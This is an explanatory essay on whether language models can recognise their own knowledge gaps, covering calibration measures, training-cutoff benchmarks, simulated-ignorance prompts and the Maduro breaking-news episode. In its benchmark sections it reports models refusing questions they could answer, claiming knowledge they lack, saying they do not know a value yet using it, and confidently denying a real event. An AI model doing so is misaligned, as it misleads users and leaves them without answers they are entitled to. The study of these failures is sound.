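# Can a language model keep track of what it does not know as the world, its user and its documents change?

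## What does it mean for a model to know what it does not know?

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Training on a huge collection of documents sets its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to make those predictions. After release, the weights normally don't change until the developer trains a new version. *Parametric knowledge* is what the model can answer from the weights alone, without reading documents or searching. The training documents end at a date called the *training cutoff*, so parametric knowledge doesn't include a law that takes effect a month later. Developers publish a cutoff date, but it may not match the date at which accuracy drops off.

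A model can use more than its weights to answer a question. Its *context* is the text it is given when it answers, including the question, the conversation so far, the developer's instructions and any attached files. *Retrieval* means fetching documents, by web search or from a private collection, and adding them to that context. A *knowledge gap* is a question that the model cannot answer correctly with its current weights, context and tools. *Self-knowledge* is the model's ability to tell such questions from the ones it can answer. A model that declines exactly the questions it would get wrong has perfect self-knowledge in this sense, whether or not it has any inner awareness.

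*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines *abstention* as the refusal to answer and treats it as a matter of degree, so a heavily hedged answer counts as partial abstention. It lists three reasons to abstain: the question may be ambiguous or have no answer, the model may not know enough, or an answer may conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. Lack of knowledge is the reason that matters here, but ambiguity often complicates it. For example, "Which permit do I need to rent out my flat?" has no single answer until the user says where the flat is.

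A model can also attach a degree of confidence to its answer. *Calibration* is how closely that confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard illustration, in which about 80 of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

### P(True) and P(IK)

Much of the later work builds on two measures from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI developer Anthropic.

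P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being right. The model first answers a question. The researchers then paste that answer under the question and ask the model whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model puts on "(A)". With no worked examples in the prompt, the scores clustered around 50% and were poorly calibrated. When the prompt included twenty examples and several of the model's other attempts for comparison, the largest model (52 billion weights) separated its right answers from its wrong ones reasonably well.

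P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will get a question right, estimated before it gives any answer. Models do not produce this number unprompted, so the researchers trained them to. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, with enough randomness that the answers varied, and marked each one right or wrong. A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones went into the training data as 20 copies labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The model then learned to predict the label from the question alone. "Knowing" is therefore measured as the frequency of right answers, which is two thirds for the question above. This definition can give odd results, since a model that picked numbers at random when asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would have a P(IK) of about 0.75.

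The score changed with the information in the model's context. For the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was 18%. Adding the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the context raised it to 78%, although the training had used only questions without supporting text. Articles also raised the score on average across the trivia set, and shorter articles raised it more. Hints for mathematical word problems had a similar effect. Good hints raised the score more than wrong ones, but the wrong ones still raised it somewhat.

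P(IK) did worse on new kinds of task. When the model had been trained only on trivia, P(IK) was often badly calibrated on arithmetic, code and story completion, and was usually too low. On story completion, it was low for nearly everything until the researchers added that task to the training data.

These results are for pretrained models from 2022, before the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Kadavath and colleagues also found that calibration and self-evaluation improved with size in almost every case, but that pattern may no longer hold. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) tested P(True)-style scoring on four models with downloadable weights and one frontier model, and found no systematic link between size and the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. This comparison is looser than the 2022 one because it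 mixes models from different makers and takes the best-scoring method for each, while the 2022 study used four sizes of a single design.

A more awkward problem is that P(IK) may not measure self-knowledge at all, since a high score could just mean that the question is easy for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of 12 billion weights that had the same design but different training data, using only trivia questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Where only model A was right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. Where only B was right, A's was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. Each model's average was therefore about six points higher on the questions that it alone got right. This is some evidence of self-knowledge, but the difference is small, and the general difficulty of the questions could explain much of the remaining variation in scores.

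### How calibration decays while the model stands still

The usual summary of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Sort the answers into bins by stated confidence. In each bin, take the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, ignoring the sign. Then average these differences, weighting each bin by how many answers it holds:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

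Here n is the number of answers, Bₘ is the m-th bin, acc is the share correct in it and conf its average confidence. Zero is perfect. (Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width and Kadavath and colleagues use bins with equal numbers of predictions, so figures from different papers do not always compare.)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about current rules, prices and office-holders, half with 90% confidence and half with 60%. A year later, it answers the same questions in the same way and with the same confidence, but some of the facts have changed.

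| Stated confidence | Answers | Right at first | Right a year later | Difference at first | Difference a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 (90%) | 35 (70%) | 0 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 24 (48%) | 0 | 0.12 |

At first the error is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0. A year later it is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.16. The model has not changed, but sixteen of its answers have become *stale*, meaning that they were correct at training time and are now false. A stale answer differs from a *confabulation*, which is an invented answer that was never correct.

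ECE does not measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gave 75% for every one of the 100 questions would also have started with an ECE of zero, since 75 were right, but its confidence would not show which 75. Researchers measure this separation with a ranking score called the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the example, the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.61 over the year, so the model has become worse at sorting its answers as well as too confident overall.

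Calibrating a model's confidence once does not guarantee that it will stay accurate as the world changes. The standard methods adjust the model's probabilities against a held-out set of questions, and Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. Last year's questions and answers do not meet that assumption when the model is answering questions this year.

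Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, studied the reverse case, in which the facts stay the same and the model's knowledge changes. They compared checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive stages of training, and like the 2022 study they singled out the questions that one version gets right and another gets wrong. They then tried a deliberately simple method, copying the confidence scores of an early checkpoint onto later ones. The copied scores had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.85 on the full trivia set. On the questions where knowledge had changed, the AUC was necessarily 0.5, because a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question received the same score.

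A respectable overall score can therefore hide a complete failure to detect change. Fresh scores, based on how consistently the later checkpoint produced its answer, did better on the changed questions, with AUCs of 0.73 to 0.82 across three models. Part of that performance can be matched by always trusting the later checkpoint, which gives AUCs of 0.63 to 0.78 because models mostly improve during training.

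When the world changes instead, there is no later checkpoint to consult. The same weights give the same probabilities for the same input before and after a law changes. The model's confidence can shift only if the input contains some sign of the change, such as a date, a document or a remark from the user.

### One question, three kinds of change

Most definitions in the field leave out time. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, places a piece of knowledge inside a model's "parametric" boundary if at least one phrasing of the question brings out the right answer, and inside its "outward" boundary if every tested phrasing does. In both cases, a model with weights θ must give the correct answer a to question q with a probability above some threshold ε, written P_θ(a | q) > ε. A gap therefore depends on the wording of the question as well as the model's weights. *Assessing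 the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) also observes that a change of phrasing or context can make an answerable question unanswerable while the underlying fact stays the same. But the survey's definition doesn't specify when the answer a is correct or for whom. The survey discusses outdated knowledge as a cause of bad answers but doesn't include it in the definition.

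To allow for change, the condition has to look more like P_θ(a(q, u, t) | q, c) > ε, where u is the user's situation, t is the date, and c is everything in the context, including whatever the tools have fetched. A knowledge gap therefore depends on the model's weights, context and tools, and on the state of the world at a given date, so a model can gain or lose the ability to answer a question correctly while its weights stay the same.

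In the permit question, which uses invented cities, a woman in City A wants to rent out her flat. When the model's training data ended, City A required only a simple registration, and the model correctly gives that answer.

Then, in March, the council replaces registration with a licence. The model still answers "registration" just as confidently, so it now has a gap in its knowledge. If the council brings registration back in June, the gap closes, though the model has stayed the same throughout.

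The user might instead move from City A to City B, which has required a safety certificate for ten years. Neither city has changed its law, and the model may have learned City B's rule in training. If the conversation mentions the move, the model may well know everything it needs to answer her. If the context still holds her old address, the model doesn't know that the user has moved, so it answers for City A. A web search for City A's rules won't help, because it will return an accurate, up-to-date page for the wrong city.

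The documents can also change. Suppose she has stayed in City A and the licence is in force. With the current bylaw in its context, the model can answer a question that it cannot answer from its weights, but it loses that ability when the bylaw is removed. If the context contains last year's bylaw instead, the model can give an outdated answer and cite the bylaw for it. The rodeo experiment suggests that P(IK) would rise with the current bylaw. It didn't test whether P(IK) would rise less with the old one, because it compared a relevant article with no article, not a current article with an outdated one.

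### Three different errors

"The model doesn't know its limits" can describe several failures, and a cure for one may make another worse.

**Claiming to know what one does not.** The licence case after March is an example of this error, which is the one most tests count. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures recall from the weights, with no search or supporting documents. It gives one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and gives zero for abstaining (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In a September 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, GPT-6 Astra leads with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 follows with 43. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 67%. If the index counts points per 100 questions, a score of 43 with 67% accuracy implies about 24 wrong answers and 9 abstentions, so one of the best models available still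 answered far more often than it abstained on the questions it did not get right.

Counting wrong answers is not enough, because a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a "hallucination rate" (wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly) of 0%. The lowest rate on the same page is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

**Refusing questions the model can answer.** In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a small chat model, Llama-2-7b-chat, to decline questions beyond its knowledge. The trained model correctly answered questions it knew or declined ones it didn't on up to 78.96% of the test set. Plain fine-tuning on examples also made the model refuse some questions it could have answered. They counted a question as known only if the model answered it correctly ten times out of ten, so refusing a question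 it got right nine times out of ten counted as a success.

In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both models from 2025, declined about half the questions. We can't tell from the refusal rate alone how many of those refusals were mistaken, and some caution clearly helps. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B gave acceptable descriptions equally often on that benchmark (38.80%), but Llama declined more often and hallucinated in 30.00% of cases, compared with 58.67% for Gemma. In the permit case, denial would mean that a model with the current bylaw in its context replies that it cannot know about rules after its training cutoff.

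The two errors may have partly separate causes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues in which the mechanism that registers whether a model knows of a person or thing appeared to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. If that holds widely, a familiar name could prompt an answer even when the model lacks the particular fact, and an unfamiliar name could block a fact the model has, though this extension is conjecture.

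**The model may fail to notice that the question arises.** Suppose the woman asks for help writing an advertisement for her flat, and the model writes a good one without mentioning permits. The advertisement may contain no false statement to mark wrong and no refusal to count. Or suppose she does ask about permits, and the model answers for City A without checking whether she still lives there. P(True) needs a proposed answer and P(IK) needs a question, so neither can detect a question that nobody has asked.

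The usual terms also fail to separate confident mistakes from unasked questions. Cheng and colleagues call any question that the model answers incorrectly an "unknown unknown", so the term includes confident mistakes, although a reader might expect it to mean unasked questions. The survey of knowledge boundaries leaves the term undefined on the grounds that the subject is "largely underexplored". A test of whether a model fails to raise a question would have to leave that question out of the prompt and check whether the model brings it up.

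## Does a model know where its own knowledge ends?

The gap after the end of a model's training data looks like the easiest one to recognise, because the model only has to compare an event's date with the date its information stops, rather than judge which facts it happened to learn. But there are three candidates for that second date, and they often disagree. The *stated cutoff* is the date the developer gives for the end of the training data. The *measured cutoff* is the date after which the model's accuracy drops in tests. The *claimed cutoff* is the date up to which the model says or acts as if it knows things.

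*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) reports three different indications of the knowledge cutoff of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. OpenAI states July 2024, the model's accuracy on news events drops in September 2023, and the model, when asked, gave September 2021.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers state a cutoff to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to guarantee that the model knows nothing later. The cutoff may also cover only the main training text and leave out user feedback that developers collect afterwards. This causes trouble in forecasting tests, where researchers ask a model to "predict" past events and assume that it knows nothing after its cutoff. A model's release date is a safer limit because the weights can't contain anything later, though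 instructions that a developer adds to the context can.

### The text a model predicts best

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, found a way to measure a cutoff without seeing the training data. It relies on *perplexity*, a score for how badly a model predicts a given text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) x₁ to x_N, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

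where p is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A model that gave every token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. Text that resembles the training data scores lower.

The researchers collected monthly copies of about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured the model's perplexity on the opening of each copy, dropped the most extreme scores and averaged the rest by month. They call the month with the lowest average the model's effective cutoff, because the model fits that month's version of Wikipedia best.

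Three models trained on a collection called the Pile had their lowest perplexity on the March 2020 version of Wikipedia. The Pile's makers had included a copy of Wikipedia from that month three times. The RedPajama models' training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, yet their perplexity was lowest on the mid-2019 version.

The explanation was in the training data, which RedPajama's makers had published. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in it were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose new releases still contain a lot of old material. A release from 2023, for example, includes Wikipedia text going back to 2016. The software that removes duplicates had also missed copies with small differences, and even some exact ones. In a comparison that comes close to an experiment, developers trained the same model design on a version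 of the Pile without the repeated Wikipedia copies, and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

For models whose web data ended in 2020, by contrast, perplexity on *New York Times* articles rose in early 2020, as the stated dates would suggest. A likely reason is that news articles rarely change after publication, while old versions of a frequently revised page remain in the data alongside the current one. City A's permit rules, from the earlier example, would be on a frequently revised page.

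The lowest point doesn't mark the end of a model's knowledge, because a model can fit the Wikipedia of 2019 best and still answer some questions about 2022. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Researchers still use it where they can. For example, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applied it to five models that the original study had not covered.

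### Answers about the news

LLMLagBench works with any model that can answer a question. Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them, and selected 1,713 by hand. They wanted questions that nobody could have answered before the news broke, such as the date of an actor's death. The tested model must answer briefly or write "I don't know". A second model scores each answer from 0 to 2 against the reference answer, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. An algorithm then looks for dates at which the average score shifts abruptly.

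xAI's Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 on events from 2021 until late 2024. The algorithm then found two drops close together, on 18 November 2024 and 1 January 2025, while the share of refusals rose from 6.5% to 77%. xAI states a cutoff of November 2024, which matches the first drop. The model gave its cutoff as November 2023, a year too early (the study's results table lists October 2023).

A model may misstate its own cutoff by a year because of *post-training*, in which developers follow the main training with training on example conversations. These can teach a model to recite a date regardless of what its weights contain. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B both give exactly the dates their developers state. But gpt-oss-120b gives September 2021, the stated cutoff of the much older GPT-3.5, as does the small open model OpenChat 3.5. Perhaps these models picked up the date from text written by or about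 older chatbots, but Pęzik and colleagues did not trace its origin.

A prompt can also change how recent a model's knowledge appears to be. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added an instruction giving its cutoff as November 2023, it named the summit on 15 November. They could not confirm that the model had been trained on later data, because the press was already discussing a visit in October and the model could have guessed the day. But the weights were the same both times, so the denial depended on the date in the prompt.

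Some models have no single cutoff to report. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, just before its stated cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such drops may reflect separate phases of training. But in their results, twelve models from nine developers have their first drop in February 2023. Nine developers are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same month, so a shared cause seems more plausible. It could be in the web data they all use, or the questions may get harder from that month.

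Measured cutoffs also tend to come before stated ones. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested newer models by naming only a month and repeatedly asking how a US economic outcome had turned out. The measured cutoff was the last month in which a model's score for recalling outcomes stayed above a fixed threshold. Of the seven models with both a measurable cutoff and an official one, five had a measured cutoff earlier than the official date, one matched it and one was a month later. GPT-5.5's measured cutoff was June 2025, against a stated December 2025. Claude Sonnet 5's was three months before its stated January 2026, which is the more cautious "reliable" date of the two that its developer, Anthropic, publishes. These results come from one main task and a single author, and changing the threshold moved one model's cutoff by up to nine months.

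A shortage of training data about recent months would explain the pattern. People keep writing about an event for years, so when a developer collects the training data, much of the text about the previous month has not been written yet. This is an inference, because neither Jia nor Pęzik and colleagues counted the recent documents in the training data of the models they tested.

Coverage also varies by place. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on events from 2015 to April 2025 in 22 countries. Accuracy fell and refusals rose for 2023 to 2025, as expected. But even on events before 2023, which all nine models' stated cutoffs covered, accuracy for nine of the countries was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States, and the largest difference was 40 points. A user in one of those countries can therefore learn little from a cutoff date about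 what the model knows of recent events there.

### Claims about single facts

LLMLagBench lets a model decline to answer, so the cutoff it measures partly reflects the cutoff the model claims. If a model had learned to refuse every question about events after a certain date, its score would drop at that date even if it knew about later events. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by forcing the model to choose an answer and asking about its knowledge separately. Their benchmark, FinDendro, described in a paper dated October 30, 2026, has 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026: 1,353 monthly economic figures, 540 month-end share prices and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's target interest rate. The correct answer is always the value published at the time.

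Each fact appears in four separate prompts. For inflation in June 2023, the plain question has the answer choices 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%. The "recall" question lists each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value", so the model picks a value and a claim together. The "predict" question pairs the same values with claims that the outcome is already known or unknown. The last prompt is the predict question preceded by an instruction to assume that today is May 31, 2023.

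A model could score well without remembering anything, for instance by repeating last month's figure. The researchers therefore measured accuracy only on the 1,007 figures and prices for which that trick fails, plus the 333 rate outcomes. "Unchanged" is the right answer for the interest rate in 78% of months, so they averaged accuracy across rises, cuts and unchanged months, which gives a model that always answers "unchanged" a score of one third. Chance on these 1,340 controlled facts is then

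(1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27

GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly and claimed to know 38%. These two figures have different bases, because the 38% covers all 2,226 facts. From the paper's other results one can work out the share of claims on the controlled facts alone, which gives a fairer comparison:

| Model | Correct, controlled facts | Claimed, all facts | Claimed, controlled facts (calculated) | Correct when claiming to know | Correct when disclaiming |
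|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | about 45% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | about 36% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | about 29% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | about 52% | 58% | 29% |

On the same facts, GPT-5 understated its accuracy by about 31 points, not 38, and Llama-3.3-70B overstated its accuracy by about nine. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, claimed to know about 70% of all the facts but got 36% and 37% of the controlled ones right.

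GPT-5 was right on 61% of the facts it disclaimed, which is the most surprising number in the table. That figure includes some correct guesses and combines facts from before and after its training data ended. GPT-5 was right on 75% of the disclaimed facts from the period its training data covered, compared with 33% of those from afterwards. If it either remembered a value or guessed with a 33% success rate, it remembered about 63% of the disclaimed facts from the earlier period.

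GPT-5 may be applying a strict standard for "know", rather than being unable to tell what it knows. The wrong options are about one typical month's change apart, so a rough memory of a share price could be enough to pick the right one. Someone with a rough memory might reasonably say "I don't know" and then guess well. FinDendro can't separate these explanations, because its options don't include degrees of confidence. A score like P(True), collected for the same facts, might separate them.

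The gap between what models claim to know and what they get right depends heavily on the kind of fact, which partly fits this reading. GPT-5 got 59% of share prices right but claimed to know only 5%. It answered that it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then "guessed" 55.51, which was correct to the cent. All four models in the table understated their knowledge of share prices. Claims were much closer to accuracy on the Federal Reserve's decisions, which have only three possible answers, with differences between −16 and +4 points. Llama-3.3-70B also erred in the other direction, on monthly economic figures. It claimed to know 53% of them and got 32% right, an overstatement that a strict standard for "know" can't explain.

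### Where the claims stop

Qian and colleagues also measured when each model's knowledge ended and when its claims to knowledge ended. They set a threshold halfway between chance and the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020. The measured cutoff is the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stayed above that threshold. The model's claims end in the last quarter in which it claimed knowledge at more than half its 2015–2020 rate. The table shows these dates beside the results from LLMLagBench.

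| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured on news | Measured on financial facts | Model's own answer | Claims on financial facts end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sep 2024 | not tested | Q3 2024 | Oct 2024 | Q3 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | none | not tested | Q3 2024 | Jul 2024 | Q4 2024 |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Q1 2023 | Oct 2023 | Q2 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Dec 2023 | Feb and Sep 2023 | Q2 2021 | Dec 2023 | Q1 2023 |
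| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | Nov 2024 and Jan 2025 | not tested | Oct or Nov 2023 | not tested |

Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on financial facts fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it still claimed to know facts from the next seven quarters. On news, it stayed partly accurate until September 2023. Its claims therefore stopped far too late for finance and would have stopped a little early for news. Because the two measured cutoffs are more than two years apart, no single date, including the one the model gives, would be right for both subjects.

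GPT-5 did much better. Its measured cutoff, the end of its claims and its stated cutoff all fall in the third quarter of 2024, and its own answer is one month off. It disclaimed knowledge of nearly all 231 controlled facts from after that quarter. So it recognised where its knowledge stopped, and most of its mistaken claims were about earlier facts.

The claims are somewhat informative there too. GPT-5 was right on 95% of the facts it claimed to know, 34 points more than on those it said it did not know. The gap shrinks to 18 points when comparing only facts from the same period; for GPT-4o, the same-period gap is 39 points. A user can reasonably trust GPT-5 when it says it knows a value, but "I do not know" is much weaker evidence that it lacks the answer.

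These findings need some caution because FinDendro covers only one economy and three families of financial facts, and each model saw each prompt only once. A model's multiple-choice answer about what it knows may also differ from what it would say in conversation. The cutoffs depend on the threshold used. A different threshold widened the gap between GPT-4o's knowledge and its claims from one quarter to six, though Llama-3.3-70B's gap stayed at six or seven quarters. The study includes no frontier model of 2026. HindsightBench covers newer models, but Jia did not ask them what they claimed to know.

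### Telling a model to answer from the past

To test forecasting on past events, researchers often tell the model to answer as if it were an earlier date. This works only if the model ignores everything it learned about later events, which is harder than naming a cutoff.

In FinDendro, the instruction cut GPT-5's claims of already knowing the outcome from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. Llama-3.3-70B's claims fell from 63% to zero, with no change in accuracy, but DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 37% to 46%. A model playing someone in May 2023 should say that it doesn't know June's inflation figure, so the fall in GPT-5's claims doesn't necessarily mean it is wrong about what it knows. But its answers still draw on later knowledge, so a researcher would count remembered facts as successful forecasts.

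Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, found a similar leak with 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. They told nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023, then compared questions settled before the models' stated cutoffs with questions settled after them. They scored the forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the gap between them. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned anything after January 2023, so reading it would not have revealed the leak. Models trained specifically to reason had larger gaps.

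The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. By the dates they used, that quarter fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), which looks like leaked knowledge. But FinDendro puts the end of DeepSeek-V3.2's financial knowledge at the third quarter of 2024. If its knowledge of other subjects ends there too, the check is weaker, because the questions came after both models' knowledge ended.

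Naming a past date may even lead a model to use what it learned about that period. Jia gave models monthly snapshots of the US economy and asked which way markets would move, sometimes showing the date and sometimes hiding it. In all six 2026-generation models tested, showing the date increased the difference in pessimism between crisis months and calm ones. When Jia attached a false date to the figures, the models' pessimism followed the false date.

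Better wording helps somewhat when a prompt tells a model to answer as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) introduced three sets of questions for testing such prompts, and the hardest set asks about the consequences of an event the model is supposed not to know about. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate their cutoff and recall relevant facts with their years before answering. This raised GPT-4o's success rate on the hardest set from 51% to 66%. Asking it instead to think step by step lowered the rate to 25%, possibly because the reasoning brought up later events.

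They also asked Llama-3.3-70B whether historical events had ever happened, under cutoffs that should have made it answer "no". The two-step prompt raised its success rate from 72% to about 90%. But a "no" shows only that the model gave the required answer, and FinDendro's results suggest that a model can deny knowing a fact and still use it.

The more reliable solution is to train a model only on text from before the chosen date. Qian and colleagues tested eleven such models, all small. The models' accuracy was close to chance on both sides of their cutoffs, so the test could not show whether a larger model trained this way would know where its knowledge ends.

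## Does a model know what the date is and that it has missed events?

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of *Wired*, asked several chatbots about the raid. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity, a search service built on language models, replied that no credible reporting supported the premise of the question and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". Barrett asked the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus for an explanation. According to Marcus's article *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Google's system did not make this mistake.

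CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, argues that ChatGPT had not searched the web. The version Barrett used had a training cutoff of September 2024, so its training data could not have included the raid. When the Tow Center asked the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. But Marcus had found that the error was gone within a couple of hours and suspected that OpenAI had patched it, so the later test may not show how the system worked on the first morning.

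A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean that Perplexity used less computing power on the question and may have answered from old data. Neither account says whether Claude or Google's system searched, though either would have needed outside information to confirm the raid.

A model may also find the news and still not accept it. In a separate test, published no later than 5 January by the Indian news outlet Republic World (2026), ChatGPT drew on news articles about the capture but called the reports speculative and rejected the premise. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture.

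*Wired* called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with a training cutoff, while CJR called the failure to search a product defect. Deciding when to search is a separate problem. A chatbot that hasn't searched can still say it doesn't know, but ChatGPT and Perplexity told the user that the event had not happened.

### When a missing record is evidence

If a president had been captured in 2015, thousands of documents in a model's training data would mention it. If the model has no trace of such an event, that is good evidence that it never happened. The same reasoning fails for an event after the training cutoff, because the training data would contain no trace of it whether or not it happened.

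Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes. It gives the probability that a claim is true, given that the model has no record of the event:

P(true | no record) = P(no record | true) × P(true) / [P(no record | true) × P(true) + P(no record | false) × P(false)]

Suppose a surprising claim has a 30% chance of being true before the model consults its memory. Suppose also that 2% of true events of this size leave no record in the training data, and that false ones never leave one. For a date well before the cutoff, the probability is

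0.02 × 0.3 / (0.02 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7) = 0.006 / 0.706 ≈ 0.008

or under 1%. After the cutoff, every true event lacks a record, so the probability is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7) = 0.3, exactly where it started. The last months before the cutoff fall in between if the training data covers them thinly, as the measured cutoffs suggest.

| Date of the supposed event | True events that leave no record | Chance that the claim is true |
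|---|---|---|
| Well before the cutoff | 2% | 0.8% |
| Last months before the cutoff | 50% (assumed) | 18% |
| After the cutoff | 100% | 30% |

Even when a claim has a 30% chance of being true, "no" is the better guess. A test that allowed only yes or no would reward a model for denying every such claim, with a score of about 70%. The mistake in the Maduro replies was their certainty, which only the first row of the table could justify.

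A model needs its own training cutoff and the date of the supposed event to choose the right row. Barrett was asking about news, which could have happened at any time up to the present, so the model also needed today's date. A model that treats the last day of its training data as today will put every current event in the first or second row.

We don't know that ChatGPT or Perplexity made this mistake. Both replies resemble fact-checking articles, which are common online, and a model could reproduce that style without weighing any evidence. The faulty inference is still a plausible explanation, which is a reason to ask whether models know the date.

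### The stated year and the year implied by verbs

A language model has no clock. It can read the date in its context or guess it from patterns in its training data. Telling it the date does not always help. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* cites a November 2025 post in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a model that would not accept that it was 2025 and kept making up reasons why he must be tricking it.

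In the paper, researchers at Stanford University use two methods to measure which year a model treats as current. First, they ask the model what year it is with ten differently worded prompts and average its answers. Second, without mentioning the present, they start a sentence with "In 1960 there" and compare the probability that the next word is "was" or "were" with the probability that it is "is", "are" or "will". They repeat this for each year in a range. The model's implied current year is the first one for which the present and future forms are more likely than the past forms.

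The year implied by the verbs is a fairly good guide to when a model's training data ends. Across 13 models that had not gone through post-training, it was off by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method from *Dated Data*.

The year a model states as the current one comes from post-training. OLMo2-1B is a small open model with training data up to 2023. Before post-training, its answers averaged 2011 and varied widely with the wording of the question. After training on example conversations, it answered 2023 every time. When the researchers removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left no years, the model still answered consistently, but with 2021. When they instead added 200 to all the years in the examples, it answered 2223.

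The researchers then tried to move both years at once. They put a target year in the *system prompt*, the instructions a developer places in the context before a conversation starts. They also fine-tuned models on examples with shifted years and edited the weights directly, with one edit aimed at the stated year and another at the verbs. The table shows results for four of their eight target years on versions of OLMo2-1B, with the stated year first and the implied year second.

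| Target year | Year in system prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit aimed at stated year | Edit aimed at verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

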